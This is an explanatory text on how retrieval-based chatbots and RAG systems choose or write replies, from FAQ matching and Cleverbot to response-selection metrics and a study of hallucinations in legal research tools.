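In the Naver test, one user could not read a "burned" CD, and a similar stored question was about a movie "recorded" on a CD that the computer did not "recognize". The learned links moved the stored question from below 1,000th in the search results to 10th. Over 50 test questions, the translation method reached a mean average precision of 0.314, compared with 0.251 for BM25 and 0.183 for the plain cosine. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items are closer to the top of the list. The method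 also found questions in which someone had typed "ourlook" for "Outlook", because the training pairs contained the same mistake.

The learned links reflect the archive they came from, and they connect words that often occur together, even when their meanings differ. Xue, Jeon and Croft (2008), in *Retrieval Models for Question and Answer Archives*, learned links between words in questions and words in their answers, using about a million pairs from Wondir, an American question-and-answer service. When a question contained "cheat", the answers tended to contain "trust", "forgive" and "dump". These words show that two texts share a subject, though they are not translations of "cheat".

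### Comparing embeddings

Most newer systems compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A neural network typically learns to compute them from many examples of texts that belong together, such as duplicate questions, until the embeddings of these texts are closer to each other than to those of unrelated texts. Because the network processes the whole question at once, an embedding can reflect that "send back" means "return", whereas the translation method handled "send" and "back" separately.

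The program compares embeddings with the same cosine formula as before. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, and a single one rarely has a clear meaning. For illustration, suppose there are only three, which roughly stand for returns, kettles and delivery. The customer's question might be (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and "How do I return an item?" (0.9, 0.1, 0.2). Their cosine is

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.99 × 0.93) = 0.95.

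With (0.1, 0.9, 0) for the question about cleaning and (0.2, 0, 0.9) for the one about orders abroad, the scores compare as follows.

| Stored question | Shared words (TF-IDF) | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| How do I return an item? | 0 | 0.95 |
| How do I clean a kettle? | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Do you send orders abroad? | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The paraphrase moves from last place to first. The shop can compute the embeddings of its stored questions in advance, so when a message arrives it only has to compute the embedding of the customer's question.

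With TF-IDF, a developer can see that "kettle" caused the wrong match. A developer can't see this from an embedding, which may also miss details that a word search would catch, such as the difference between two model numbers. Many systems therefore add the two scores together, much as FAQ Finder combined word statistics with WordNet.

### Match the question, the answer or both?

A chatbot can search either the questions or the answers in its stored pairs. The questions resemble the user's message in form and length, while the answers are longer and contain more words that might match. In a test by Jeon and colleagues on 6.8 million Naver pairs, searching the question titles worked best and searching the answers worked worst, although the titles averaged 6 words and the answers 179.

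Xue and colleagues made a more detailed comparison on the Wondir pairs, with 50 test questions taken from the logs of search engines.

| What the program searched | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.163 |
| Questions only | 0.294 |
| Question and answer as one text | 0.322 |
| Question and answer with separate weights | 0.379 |
| Questions with learned word links | 0.424 |
| Questions with learned word links, plus answers | 0.489 |

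Searching the stored answers alone works poorly, but searching them along with the stored questions clearly helps. One reason is that an answer sometimes repeats the question's idea in other words, as "Just send it back to us" did in the kettle example.

Answers were also useful for learning the links. When "Everest" was in a Wondir question, the answer often contained "29,035" and "feet", because the person wanted to know the mountain's height. When "Everest" was in an answer, the question often contained "highest" and "mountain". Combining the links learned in both directions worked better than using those from either direction alone.

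However, these experiments may understate the value of searching answers. The judges counted a result as relevant only if its question meant the same as the test question, and Jeon and colleagues explicitly ignored whether the answer was correct. A result whose answer would have helped the user was therefore counted as irrelevant if its question had a different meaning.

Leuski and Traum (2011), in *NPCEditor*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. NPCEditor is software for building characters that answer spoken questions, such as Sergeant Blackwell, a life-size on-screen soldier who talked to more than 100,000 museum visitors. A writer creates the character's answers and links each to sample questions. Leuski and Traum tested three ways of choosing among Blackwell's answers, using 1,261 questions linked to 60 answers or groups of answers. A standard classifier chose an appropriate answer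 53.1% of the time. Returning the answer linked to the most similar stored question worked 57.8% of the time, and matching the user's question to the answers worked 62.0% of the time.

But NPCEditor does not look for the user's words in the answers. Leuski and Traum treat questions and answers as two different languages, and the program uses the sample questions to translate from one to the other:

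1. It compares the user's question with every sample question *s* and gives each a weight *W*ₛ, which is higher the more probable the user's words would be in a question like *s*.
2. It predicts which words the right answer will contain. For each word *a*, the predicted share is the weighted average of its shares in the linked answers, P(*a*) = Σ *W*ₛ × (share of *a* in the answer to *s*) ÷ Σ *W*ₛ.
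3. It compares this prediction with every stored answer by computing Σ P(*a*) × log(P(*a*) ÷ share of *a* in the stored answer), a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A smaller result means a better match.
4. It drops all answers that miss a minimum score. If several remain, it uses the one that the character has gone longest without giving.

Suppose one of the shop's sample questions gets a weight of 0.003, and "refund" makes up 4% of the words in its answer. Another sample question gets 0.001, and its answer does not contain "refund". The predicted share of "refund" is then 0.04 × 0.003 ÷ 0.004 = 3%. This prediction favors every stored answer that mentions refunds, including one whose own sample questions look nothing like the customer's.

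The method therefore searches the stored questions first and then the answers, which agrees with Xue and colleagues' finding that using both together works best. The conditions were also favourable, because Blackwell's answers had an average of 21 sample questions each, whereas most answers in a big archive have only one.

Neural networks did not immediately replace this method. In *Which Model Should We Use for a Real-World Conversational Dialogue System?*, Alavi, Leuski and Traum (2020) compared it with an LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word. The LSTM did adequately with millions of utterances, but the older method was clearly better with tens of thousands, which is more than most organisations have.

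### Interviews with a survivor

NPCEditor's most ambitious use lets people talk with recordings of Pinchas Gutter, a Holocaust survivor. Museums and schools have long invited survivors to tell their stories and take questions, but this will soon be impossible. In *New Dimensions in Testimony*, Traum, Jones and colleagues (2015) wanted to preserve as much of this experience as they could. A visitor asks a question aloud, speech recognition turns it into text, NPCEditor chooses a clip, and a screen shows Gutter answering.

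Every reply had to come from Gutter, so the team could not write new answers to fill gaps. They therefore collected questions before filming, from historians, museum staff, trauma specialists, likely visitors and people who had seen a film about Gutter. They added questions to draw out stories they already knew, and recorded some stories in several versions with different amounts of detail. They also filmed short replies to use when no other clip fitted.

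After the first round of filming, the team held a rehearsal in June and July 2014. Testers asked questions to a screen while human operators chose which clips to play. This showed which questions the roughly 1,400 clips could not answer, and the team invited Gutter back to answer them. *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction* (Traum, Georgila and colleagues, 2015) reports that the first clips could answer less than 70% of users' questions, while the full set of somewhat under 2,000 could answer more than 95%.

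Wallace had used A.L.I.C.E.'s logs in a similar way, but he needed tens of thousands of categories. Gutter's visitors know what he is there to talk about, which narrows their questions. *How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?* (Artstein, Leuski and colleagues, 2015) concluded that several hundred statements are enough for short conversations on a limited topic.

NPCEditor also needed sample questions in visitors' own words. The team linked 6,947 questions to suitable clips by hand.

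| Source | Questions |
|---|---|
| Interviewer, while filming | 1,546 |
| Testers, with human operators choosing the clips | 1,753 |
| Testers of the automatic system, late 2014 | 1,825 |
| Testers of the automatic system, early 2015, mostly at a museum | 1,823 |

Traum and colleagues evaluated the system on 400 other questions from a day of testing. They rated possible replies from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (a direct answer) and counted 3 and 4 as appropriate. When the system declined to answer 20% of the questions, 16% got a wrong clip and almost two thirds got an appropriate one. With a stricter minimum score, it declined 30%, while wrong clips fell to 10–11% and appropriate ones to just under 60%. Training on all the sample questions led to about a third fewer errors than training on the interviewer's questions alone, and errors were still falling as the team added more questions.

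These figures somewhat overstate how well the system answers visitors. All 400 questions had a suitable clip, which is not true of everything visitors ask, and a rating of 3 includes replies that address the question only indirectly. Because a suitable clip was always available, the failures in the remaining third were mostly selection errors or unnecessary refusals.

Speech recognition errors caused some of the wrong clips. Google's recogniser got only about 5% of words wrong, but it was bad at the names that mattered. It transcribed "Where is Lodz", the Polish city where Gutter was born, as "where is lunch". At a museum in Illinois, it turned "Have you ever met Hitler?" into "mermaid Hitler", and Gutter asked the visitor to repeat the question. But perfect transcripts would have reduced the share of wrong clips only from 16% to 14%, so choosing the right clip was the bigger problem.

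The project accepts a limited choice of answers to keep every answer authentic. The editors left in the long pauses in which Gutter gathered his thoughts. They joined the clips with visible dissolves, instead of hiding the joins with animation, so that viewers could see where each answer began. Even when the system picks the wrong clip, viewers hear something Gutter really said. One student in Los Angeles noticed that he sometimes answered a different question but found the reply interesting anyway, and another started asking less specific questions. A customer who needs help with a kettle would be less tolerant of an answer to a different question.

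### When the closest question has a different answer

Learned word links and embeddings help a program recognise the same question in different words. They do much less for the opposite problem, where two questions have nearly the same words but different answers. When Xue and colleagues entered "who is the leader of india", their best method returned these five questions, in this order (lightly corrected):

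1. Who is the prime minister of India?
2. Who is current vice prime minister of India?
3. Who is the army chief of India?
4. Who is the finance minister of India?
5. Who is the first prime minister of India?

All five questions are about leaders of India, and each has a different answer. Xue and colleagues rightly presented the list as an improvement, since an ordinary search had put "who is agashthy" first. But a chatbot that prints only one answer needs the right question to come first.

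Negation is harder still. Suppose the shop has stored "Can I return a kettle I have used?", with the answer "Only if it is faulty", and a customer asks "Can I return a kettle I have *not* used?" If "not" occurs in half of the stored questions, its TF-IDF weight is only log 2 = 0.69, compared with 2.30 for "return" and "used" and 3.91 for "kettle", so the cosine of the two questions is 0.99. The customer gets the wrong answer, with a far higher score than any correct match in the earlier TF-IDF example. Setting a minimum score cannot prevent this, because a minimum high enough to reject 0.99 would reject almost every correct match.

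Embeddings can fail in the same way, since the two questions share a subject and nearly all their words. A network can learn that "not" matters, but it needs training examples in which a single word changes the answer. Dates cause similar errors. A customer who asks about opening hours on 24 December may get the hours for the 26th.

The shop can store both versions of a question, so that the one matching the customer's exact wording ranks first. It can also let customers check the match themselves. FAQ Finder displayed five results, and Xue and colleagues recommended showing a list of stored questions first and an answer only after the user has picked one. Someone asking about the prime minister will not pick a question about the finance minister. A chatbot that shows only the answer is quicker to use, but users can't see which stored question it matched and may not notice that it answered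 a different one from theirs.

Even an exact match can return a wrong answer if the right one changes over time. In the conversations from Illinois, a visitor asked Gutter how old he was. In the clip that played, he said he was born in 1932 and that the current year was 2014, and added "you can make your own reckoning". That current year was soon out of date, but later visitors could still work out his age from his year of birth.

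## Choosing a reply from logs of human conversation

Pinchas Gutter recorded his answers for museum visitors to question later. Logs of conversations, such as a shop's chats with its customers or public exchanges on social media, contain far more replies. Nobody has to write these replies for the chatbot, and they cover almost any subject in the words people use. But each reply was written to somebody else, so one that was true for one customer may be false for another.

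### Jabberwacky and Cleverbot

In 1982, the programmer Rollo Carpenter had the idea of a chatbot that reuses its users' lines. He put one online as Jabberwacky in 1996, and it became Cleverbot in 2006. According to the program's website, as quoted in *Jabberwacky* (Rettberg, 2004), it had "no hard-coded rules" and used only what it had learnt from users.

*Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), published by Carpenter's company Existor, explains the basic method with an example that starts from an empty database. A user types "hello". The program stores this as an opening line and, having no other line stored, replies "hello". The user types "how are you?", which the program stores as a reply to "hello". It now has two lines to choose from, and answers "how are you?" with "how are you?" After that, every message from a user adds a row containing the program's last line and the user's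 reply to it.

In a large database, many stored lines could follow a message. Carpenter said in a video quoted in Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human* that tens of thousands of people may have replied to "how are you?". To choose among the replies, Cleverbot uses the earlier part of the conversation, looking for the past conversations that overlap most with it. The online version searched its database three times for each reply, and a version for contests searched 42 times. Existor says the program compares whole lines instead of looking for keywords, but the company has not disclosed how the program computes similarity, so outsiders cannot tell how much the earlier lines affect the choice.

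The company estimated that the program had taken part in seven or eight billion exchanges by January 2016. The program had kept about 1.4 billion of them and was using 279 million to choose its replies.

### A speaker made of millions of people

When a journalist told Jabberwacky that it was a bot, it replied that he was the bot and that it was a human. *Bots Will Be Bots* (Maass, 2005) explains that most people who talk to the program are human, tell it so and call it a bot, and that it later repeats those lines to others. This is a selection error, because the lines were true when people typed them but false when the program used them. The program also sometimes treated Maass as someone named Shannon or Jenny.

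Existor acknowledges that Cleverbot can change the subject suddenly and forgets names and preferences. Comparing whole conversations makes a consistent reply more likely, but nothing in the published method prevents the program from giving one person's age and another person's job as its own. Bruce and Sue Wilcox spent a long time removing contradictions from Suzette's replies, which nobody could do for Cleverbot's 279 million rows.

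### Should a chatbot learn from the public?

A.L.I.C.E.'s editors decided on every reply. In *History of Alice*, Wallace compares a program that learns automatically from its users to a child sent to learn language "on the street", and argues that someone would still have to separate the good material from the bad. If a user tells Cleverbot that Paris is in Italy, Cleverbot can repeat that line to the next person who asks about Paris.

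Carpenter's company does some editing, using filters that favour longer lines without internal repetition and largely exclude swearing and explicit sexual remarks. The filters rely heavily on lists of phrases that people compiled by hand, which cannot catch false statements in polite language. The English lists are the most complete, although English accounted for under 29% of use among people who spoke to the program through a microphone in September 2015.

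The main argument for learning from users is scale. Wallace told Maass that a good botmaster might add one answer per minute, so 10,000 answers would take about seven days of non-stop work. Cleverbot was gaining at least four million exchanges a day, which would take one person more than seven and a half years to write at that rate without stopping. Cleverbot also picked up languages for which nobody had written any rules. It could not handle the Greek alphabet properly until late 2014, but by October 2015 it had nearly 40,000 rows in Greek.

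A large store of logged conversation is an advantage in small talk, where an odd reply does the user no harm, though contests give mixed evidence of how much it helps. A version of Jabberwacky called George beat A.L.I.C.E. to the Loebner Prize. But Rettberg's students found Jabberwock, a rival with hand-written content, more human than Jabberwacky, because it hid gaps in its content by stammering or changing the subject. Wallace's objection is decisive for a shop's chatbot, because one customer's false claim about refunds could become its answer to other customers.

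### Old replies against new ones on Twitter

Researchers who worked with public logs could publish their methods and compare them. In 2011, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan, in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, tested whether a program should reuse an old reply or compose a new one. They collected about 1.3 million Twitter conversations and kept the opening message and first reply of each. They then built programs that worked in three ways:

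- **Matching messages.** The program finds the stored message most similar to the user's and prints the reply it received.
- **Matching replies.** The program ignores the stored messages and prints the reply that is itself most similar to the user's message.
- **Translation.** The program treats a reply as a translation of the message. It learns pairs of phrases, such as "wish me luck" and "good luck", and assembles a new reply from them.

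Standard translation software did badly at first because message and reply are in the same language, and it learned that the best translation of most words is the word itself. It answered a tweet about a soup that "smells gorgeous" by repeating nearly the whole tweet and ending with "you smell gorgeous!" To prevent this, the team removed pairs in which one phrase contained the other and penalised overlap between the two sides.

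For each comparison, three raters saw 200 tweets, each with one reply from each of two methods, and chose the better reply. The table shows how often the majority preferred the method named first.

| Comparison | Preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Translation or matching messages | 64.5% |
| Translation or matching replies | 59.3% |
| Matching replies or matching messages | 57.8% |
| Translation or a random common reply | 88.0% |
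| Translation or a person's actual reply | 14.5% |

Raters preferred the translated replies to the retrieved ones. Ritter and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people had written the retrieved replies and the translated ones were often ungrammatical. But a reply written for someone else rarely fitted the new message closely enough. One tweet asked for help with entering the writer's parents' house in a home makeover contest. Comparing the tweet with stored messages produced a remark about potty training, and comparing it with stored replies produced an invitation to do laundry at "my parents house". The translated reply also made little sense, but it mentioned a makeover. Raters only chose the better of two replies, so a preferred reply was not necessarily a good one.

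It is also surprising that matching messages came last, because comparing questions with questions worked best in the Naver archive. Ritter and colleagues suggest that finding a reply through an old message adds a step where the program can go wrong. The material probably matters too, because people who ask the same question need the same answer, while people who tweet about their parents' house may need quite different replies.

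### What counts as a suitable reply

Three years later, Ji, Lu and Li (2014), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation*, combined the two kinds of matching. Their store held 618,104 comments on 38,016 posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. The program picks out some candidates with quick comparisons, then gives each one a total score,

score = *w*₁ × match₁ + *w*₂ × match₂ + … ,

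where each match is a different measure of fit and the program learns the weights from examples that people have labelled. With measures that compare the user's message only with stored comments, the top reply was suitable for 48.9% of test messages. Adding the similarity between the message and the original post raised this to 56.7%, so the old message does contain useful information. With all measures, including learned word links like those from the question archives, the figure was 63.7%.

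The posts came from a circle of Chinese researchers in language technology and machine learning, who often wrote about the same subjects, so the result might be lower for the general public. More importantly, a "suitable" reply could be false, because judges accepted a reply if they could not tell that it had originally belonged to another post. When a post asks where a conference will be held in two years, Ji and colleagues list "New York, as I heard" as a suitable reply, even if the conference will be elsewhere. They write that a reply in this kind of conversation has to be appropriate, whereas an answer in a question archive has to solve a problem.

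Some replies clearly failed even by this standard. Under a post about Professor Wang's new course, the program printed a comment from someone who wanted to attend Professor Li's. When a man wrote that he had checked and a well-known namesake was not his grandfather, the program expressed amazement that the namesake was his grandfather. As with the customer's unused kettle, the word "not" reversed the meaning but hardly changed the match.

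### Scoring replies with two encoders

One of the measures in the Weibo system learns to convert messages and replies into lists of numbers that it can compare directly. For example, it learned to match "Italy" in a message with "Sicily" and "travel" in a reply. Later systems used neural networks for this. Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, tested such networks on almost a million technical support conversations between Ubuntu users.

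Their task was response selection, which means picking the best reply to a message from a fixed list of candidates. An encoder is a network that turns a text into an embedding. One encoder reads the conversation so far and produces the embedding *c*, and another reads a candidate reply and produces *r*. The program then estimates

probability that the reply comes next = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*c*ᵀ*Mr* + *b*)).

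Here *M* is a table of learned weights. Multiplying *r* by *M* gives, roughly, the embedding of a conversation that the reply would suit. To compute *c*ᵀ*Mr*, the program multiplies each number in that embedding by the matching number in *c* and adds up the products. It then adds a constant, *b*, and the rest of the formula converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. During training, the program adjusts all these numbers so that conversations paired with their real replies score near 1 and those paired with random lines score near 0.

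Suppose a customer asks the shop, "Can I still return this after three weeks?" Let *c* be (2, 1) and *b* be −2. The candidates are lines that staff have typed before.

| Candidate | *Mr* | *c*ᵀ*Mr* + *b* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, you have 30 days. | (1.9, 0.3) | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| No, you only have 14 days. | (1.9, 0.2) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Your parcel left on Monday. | (0.3, 0.4) | −1.0 | 0.27 |
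| You're welcome! | (−0.5, 0.6) | −2.4 | 0.08 |

The program correctly identifies that the question calls for a time limit, but it cannot determine which limit is in force. A small change in the customer's wording could reverse the order of the top two replies.

### What recall measures

Researchers usually grade response selection by recall. In the common version of the Ubuntu test, the program ranks ten candidates for the next line of a conversation, including the real one and nine random lines from elsewhere. Recall@*k* is the share of conversations in which the real line is among the program's top *k*. Guessing would give a recall@1 of 10% and a recall@5 of 50%. Lowe and colleagues' best network reached a recall@1 of about 60%, compared with 41% for TF-IDF.

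The measure takes little work because the log supplies the right answers. *Enhancing Dialogue Systems with Discourse-Level Understanding Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) explains that a candidate counts as correct only if it was the actual next line. If a volunteer once typed a command that did not work, the program gets a point for choosing that command and no point for choosing a better one. If the shop's log dates from before January, when the return period fell to 14 days, a program could score 100% while giving only outdated answers, such as "Yes, you have 30 days."

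A program with high recall may still do poorly with its full store. Suppose a random wrong line outscores the real one 1% of the time, independently of the others. With nine wrong lines, the real one comes first in 0.99⁹ ≈ 91% of tests. In a store of 100,000 lines, about 1,000 would rank above it. Some of those might be good replies, but recall does not measure how many.

The Ubuntu logs also have faults. Many people were talking at once in the chat rooms, and *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) notes that some lines went missing when researchers separated the conversations. The "correct" reply may therefore answer a message that is missing from the program's input. Even people cannot always pick out the correct reply. Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, gave people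 the same kind of test and found that programs did about as well as novices but worse than experts. Recall therefore measures something about conversational skill, but a program can have that skill and still be unable to distinguish true replies from false ones.

### Replies that fit everything

At the 2008 Loebner Prize final, a judge asked Jabberwacky whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. According to the University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008), it answered that "if we had some deja vu, we'd know then", and that otherwise it was hard to say. The second half of that answer could follow almost any difficult question. Programs that learn from logs are prone to choosing vague lines like this because people use them so often.

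Google ran into the problem with Smart Reply, a feature launched in 2015 in its email app Inbox that suggests three short replies, such as "Sounds good", for the user to tap. In *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), the Google researcher Greg Corrado wrote that an early prototype tended to suggest "I love you" in reply to seemingly anything. Google fixed this by accounting for how common each reply is overall.

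Suppose "Thanks!" is the reply to 3% of all emails and also to 3% of lunch invitations, while "Friday works for me" is the reply to 1% of lunch invitations but only 0.01% of all emails. A program that ranks replies to an invitation by probability alone scores "Thanks!" three times as high as "Friday works for me". If the program instead divides each reply's frequency after invitations by its frequency after all emails, "Thanks!" scores 3 ÷ 3 = 1 and "Friday works for me" scores 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100.

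Ji and colleagues dealt with the same problem more crudely, by deleting comments of fewer than five Chinese characters, such as "Wow." *End-to-end dialogue systems on Ubuntu dialogue corpus*, an internship report from McGill University, observes that retrieved replies are almost never generic but are often off topic because they are so specific. The more detailed a stored reply is, the more it contains that applies only to the conversation it came from.

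Smart Reply largely avoided this by suggesting replies from a list of short, common ones and letting the user, who knows whether Friday works, decide what to send. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues reported in *Smart Reply* (2016) that the system assisted with 10% of replies sent from Inbox on mobile devices. A year later, Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues described a version that scored replies with two encoders and needed far less computing power to make suggestions of the same quality.

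### From choosing replies to writing them

In 2020, Roller, Dinan and colleagues at Facebook compared retrieval, generation and a hybrid of the two in *Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot*. The hybrid retrieved a stored reply and gave it to a language model as input, which the model could copy, adapt or ignore. In the first comparison, with a fairly small language model, raters preferred retrieval to the hybrid and the hybrid to pure generation.

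Retrieval's early lead over generation did not last. The generated replies had been short and dull, and they improved greatly once Roller and colleagues at Facebook set a minimum length, so retrieval's lead had depended partly on the settings of the generative models. Much larger models also helped, and one that generated its replies without retrieving any was among the best. In a comparison with Google's chatbot Meena, 75% of raters said they would rather have a long conversation with Facebook's model. Roller and colleagues reported that their best models still contradicted themselves, forgot things and made up facts.

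A model that writes new sentences can still reproduce the faults of the logs it was trained on. Existor trained a small language model on 7.5 million rows of Cleverbot's conversations. When a user told the model that it was not real, it replied that it was. It had composed the reply word by word, but it had learned from the same people who had taught Jabberwacky to call itself human.

Large language models have since taken over almost all open conversation, and logs are now used mainly to train them. Gmail has also used Google's Gemini model to write longer suggested replies since 2024. Two-encoder scoring is still widely used, but now usually to pick passages for RAG.

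## Letting a language model write the reply from retrieved passages

The hybrid chatbot that Roller and colleagues tested gave a language model one stored reply to work from, while RAG gives it passages from documents. The search still determines which passages the model receives, but the model writes the reply instead of the system printing text that somebody wrote earlier.

### Seven steps from policy to reply

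The customer with the three-week-old kettle and no receipt is within the shop's 30-day limit and can get an exchange or a credit note, but not a refund. A typical RAG system handles the customer's question in seven steps, the first two done in advance, and an error can occur at any step.

1. **Splitting.** The program cuts the shop's documents into short passages. If a cut falls in the wrong place, one passage ends with the rule for customers with a receipt, and the next begins "If you don't have one, we can offer a credit note", which no longer mentions receipts.
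2. **Indexing.** It computes an embedding for each passage and stores it with the text. If the shop changes its policy and nobody rebuilds the index, the program keeps searching the old version.
3. **Retrieving.** It computes an embedding for the question and picks, say, the 20 closest passages, often with the help of a word search such as BM25. A guide to descaling kettles may crowd out the passage on lost receipts.
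4. **Reranking.** A slower model reads the question together with each of the 20 passages and keeps the best five. It may keep five passages about the 30-day limit and drop the only one about receipts.
5. **Prompting.** The program combines the passages, the question and some instructions, such as "use only these passages", into one text for the language model. If it leaves out the dates of the passages, the model can't tell this year's policy from last year's.
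6. **Writing.** The model composes the reply. It may promise a refund, which the policy allows only with a receipt.
7. **Citing.** The model, or another program afterwards, attaches a source to each claim. A correct sentence about credit notes may get a link to the page on delivery.

An outdated index causes store errors. Bad splitting, retrieving and reranking cause selection errors, and the last two steps cause composition errors.

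### The formula from 2020

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the design its name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used two encoders, one for passages and one for questions. The program picked the best five or ten passages and gave each a weight, P(passage | question), which rises with the match between the two embeddings. A small language model then read the question with one passage at a time, and the program combined the results:

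P(reply | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(reply | question, passage).

The sum is over the retrieved passages. The last factor is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each word of the reply in turn.

Suppose the search finds two passages for the kettle question, one on lost receipts with a weight of 0.6 and one on refunds with a weight of 0.4. Given the first passage, the model assigns "credit note" a probability of 0.9 and "refund" 0.05. Given the second, it assigns them 0.1 and 0.8. "Credit note" then scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 and "refund" scores 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.35, so the customer gets the right answer. If the search had swapped the two weights, "refund" would have scored higher, 0.50 to 0.42, even though the passages were the same.

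In a second version, the program computes the sum separately for each word, so different words can come from different passages. When this version wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on one passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another to begin *A Farewell to Arms*. The passages had little effect after the first word of each title. The model could complete *The Sun Also Rises* without any passage because it had learned the title in training.

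On a standard set of questions, the system gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for a far larger model that answered without retrieving any text. It was also right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage over programs that can only copy an answer from a passage. For a shop it is also a risk, because a customer cannot tell whether a reply comes from the shop's policy or from what the model learned about other shops in training.

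Developers today rarely use this formula. They usually take a finished language model, which nobody has trained together with the search, and put all the passages into one prompt:

P(reply | question) = Π P(next word | question, all passages, earlier words).

The model can therefore use passages together, for example by applying the 30-day limit from one and the rule on receipts from another. But the formula no longer gives each passage a separate weight, so a developer cannot calculate which passage a word depended on, as Lewis and colleagues did with the Hemingway titles. A citation is now a separate claim, which can be wrong even if the sentence before it is right.

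In many assistants, the model also runs the search. It writes the search terms, reads a list of results with a short extract from each page (a snippet), and may then open pages or search again. In August 2026, Walters, Chen and Toni asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026). Luna searched once, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing PayPal's own website. Chriss's successor had taken over on 1 March, and the cited page was out of date.

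### Approved passages, unapproved sentences

A shop whose chatbot prints stored answers can check them all in advance. With RAG, the chatbot can answer messages that nobody foresaw. If a customer writes that the kettle was a present, that it came without a receipt and that 29 days have passed, the model can combine the rules that apply. But the shop has approved only the passages and can't check the reply in advance, because the model writes it after the customer asks.

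A generated reply may not be the right answer to any question, whereas a wrong reply from a question-answer store is usually the right answer to a different one. Corrections are also less certain, because editing a passage changes only what the model reads, while editing a stored answer changes the wording for every customer who gets it. The model may also reply differently to the same question on different days, so one successful test does not guarantee that the next reply will be good.

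### A test of legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to pay for RAG, and some of the companies selling it to them promised to avoid or even eliminate hallucinations (made-up information). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these products in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The first two searched large collections of cases and statutes, while the third searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers.

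The team wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could pick questions to suit the results. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption. Three people with legal training graded all the replies by hand. A fourth person, who did not see the earlier grades, checked 48 replies and agreed on 85%.

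A reply counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or attributed a claim to a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, leaves out incomplete replies.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete replies |
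|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

GPT-4, which answered from memory, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. But when Magesh and colleagues counted only direct answers, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. Much of their advantage came from answering fewer questions.

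Most of the printed examples are wrong descriptions of real cases. One answer from Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. Another stated that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which a state court cannot do on a question of federal law. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on car searches as valid and cited the case that had overturned it. When the team asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real opinion by someone else, in a case where the plaintiff's surname was Luther.

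The tools displayed the documents they had retrieved, so the team could often infer what had gone wrong. One hallucination could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong place, court or law, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning or reading | 28% | 61% | 49% |
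| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Search was the bigger problem for Lexis+ AI. For example, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", it found a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Westlaw's tool often found relevant cases but misread them, so better search alone would not have fixed its errors. When a tool cited a source that did not apply, the team couldn't always tell whether the search or the model was at fault, because they couldn't see which parts of a document the model had received.

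### What the vendors and critics replied

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Critics objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not Thomson Reuters's tool for general legal research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a law firm's head of knowledge services put one of the study's failed questions to the Westlaw tool, which answered it correctly. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to that tool. The company then provided access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two.

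Mike Dahn, who was in charge of Westlaw's products, responded for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real questions. He suspected the researchers had used types of question that customers rarely ask. This is a reasonable objection to treating 33% as the error rate in daily use, and Magesh and colleagues agree that their questions were deliberately hard and do not represent what lawyers typically ask. But strange questions do not explain the result, because the tools did best on questions with a false assumption, probably the least typical kind, and also had high hallucination rates on general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Thomson Reuters did not publish its test questions or answers with the 90% figure, so outsiders cannot check it.

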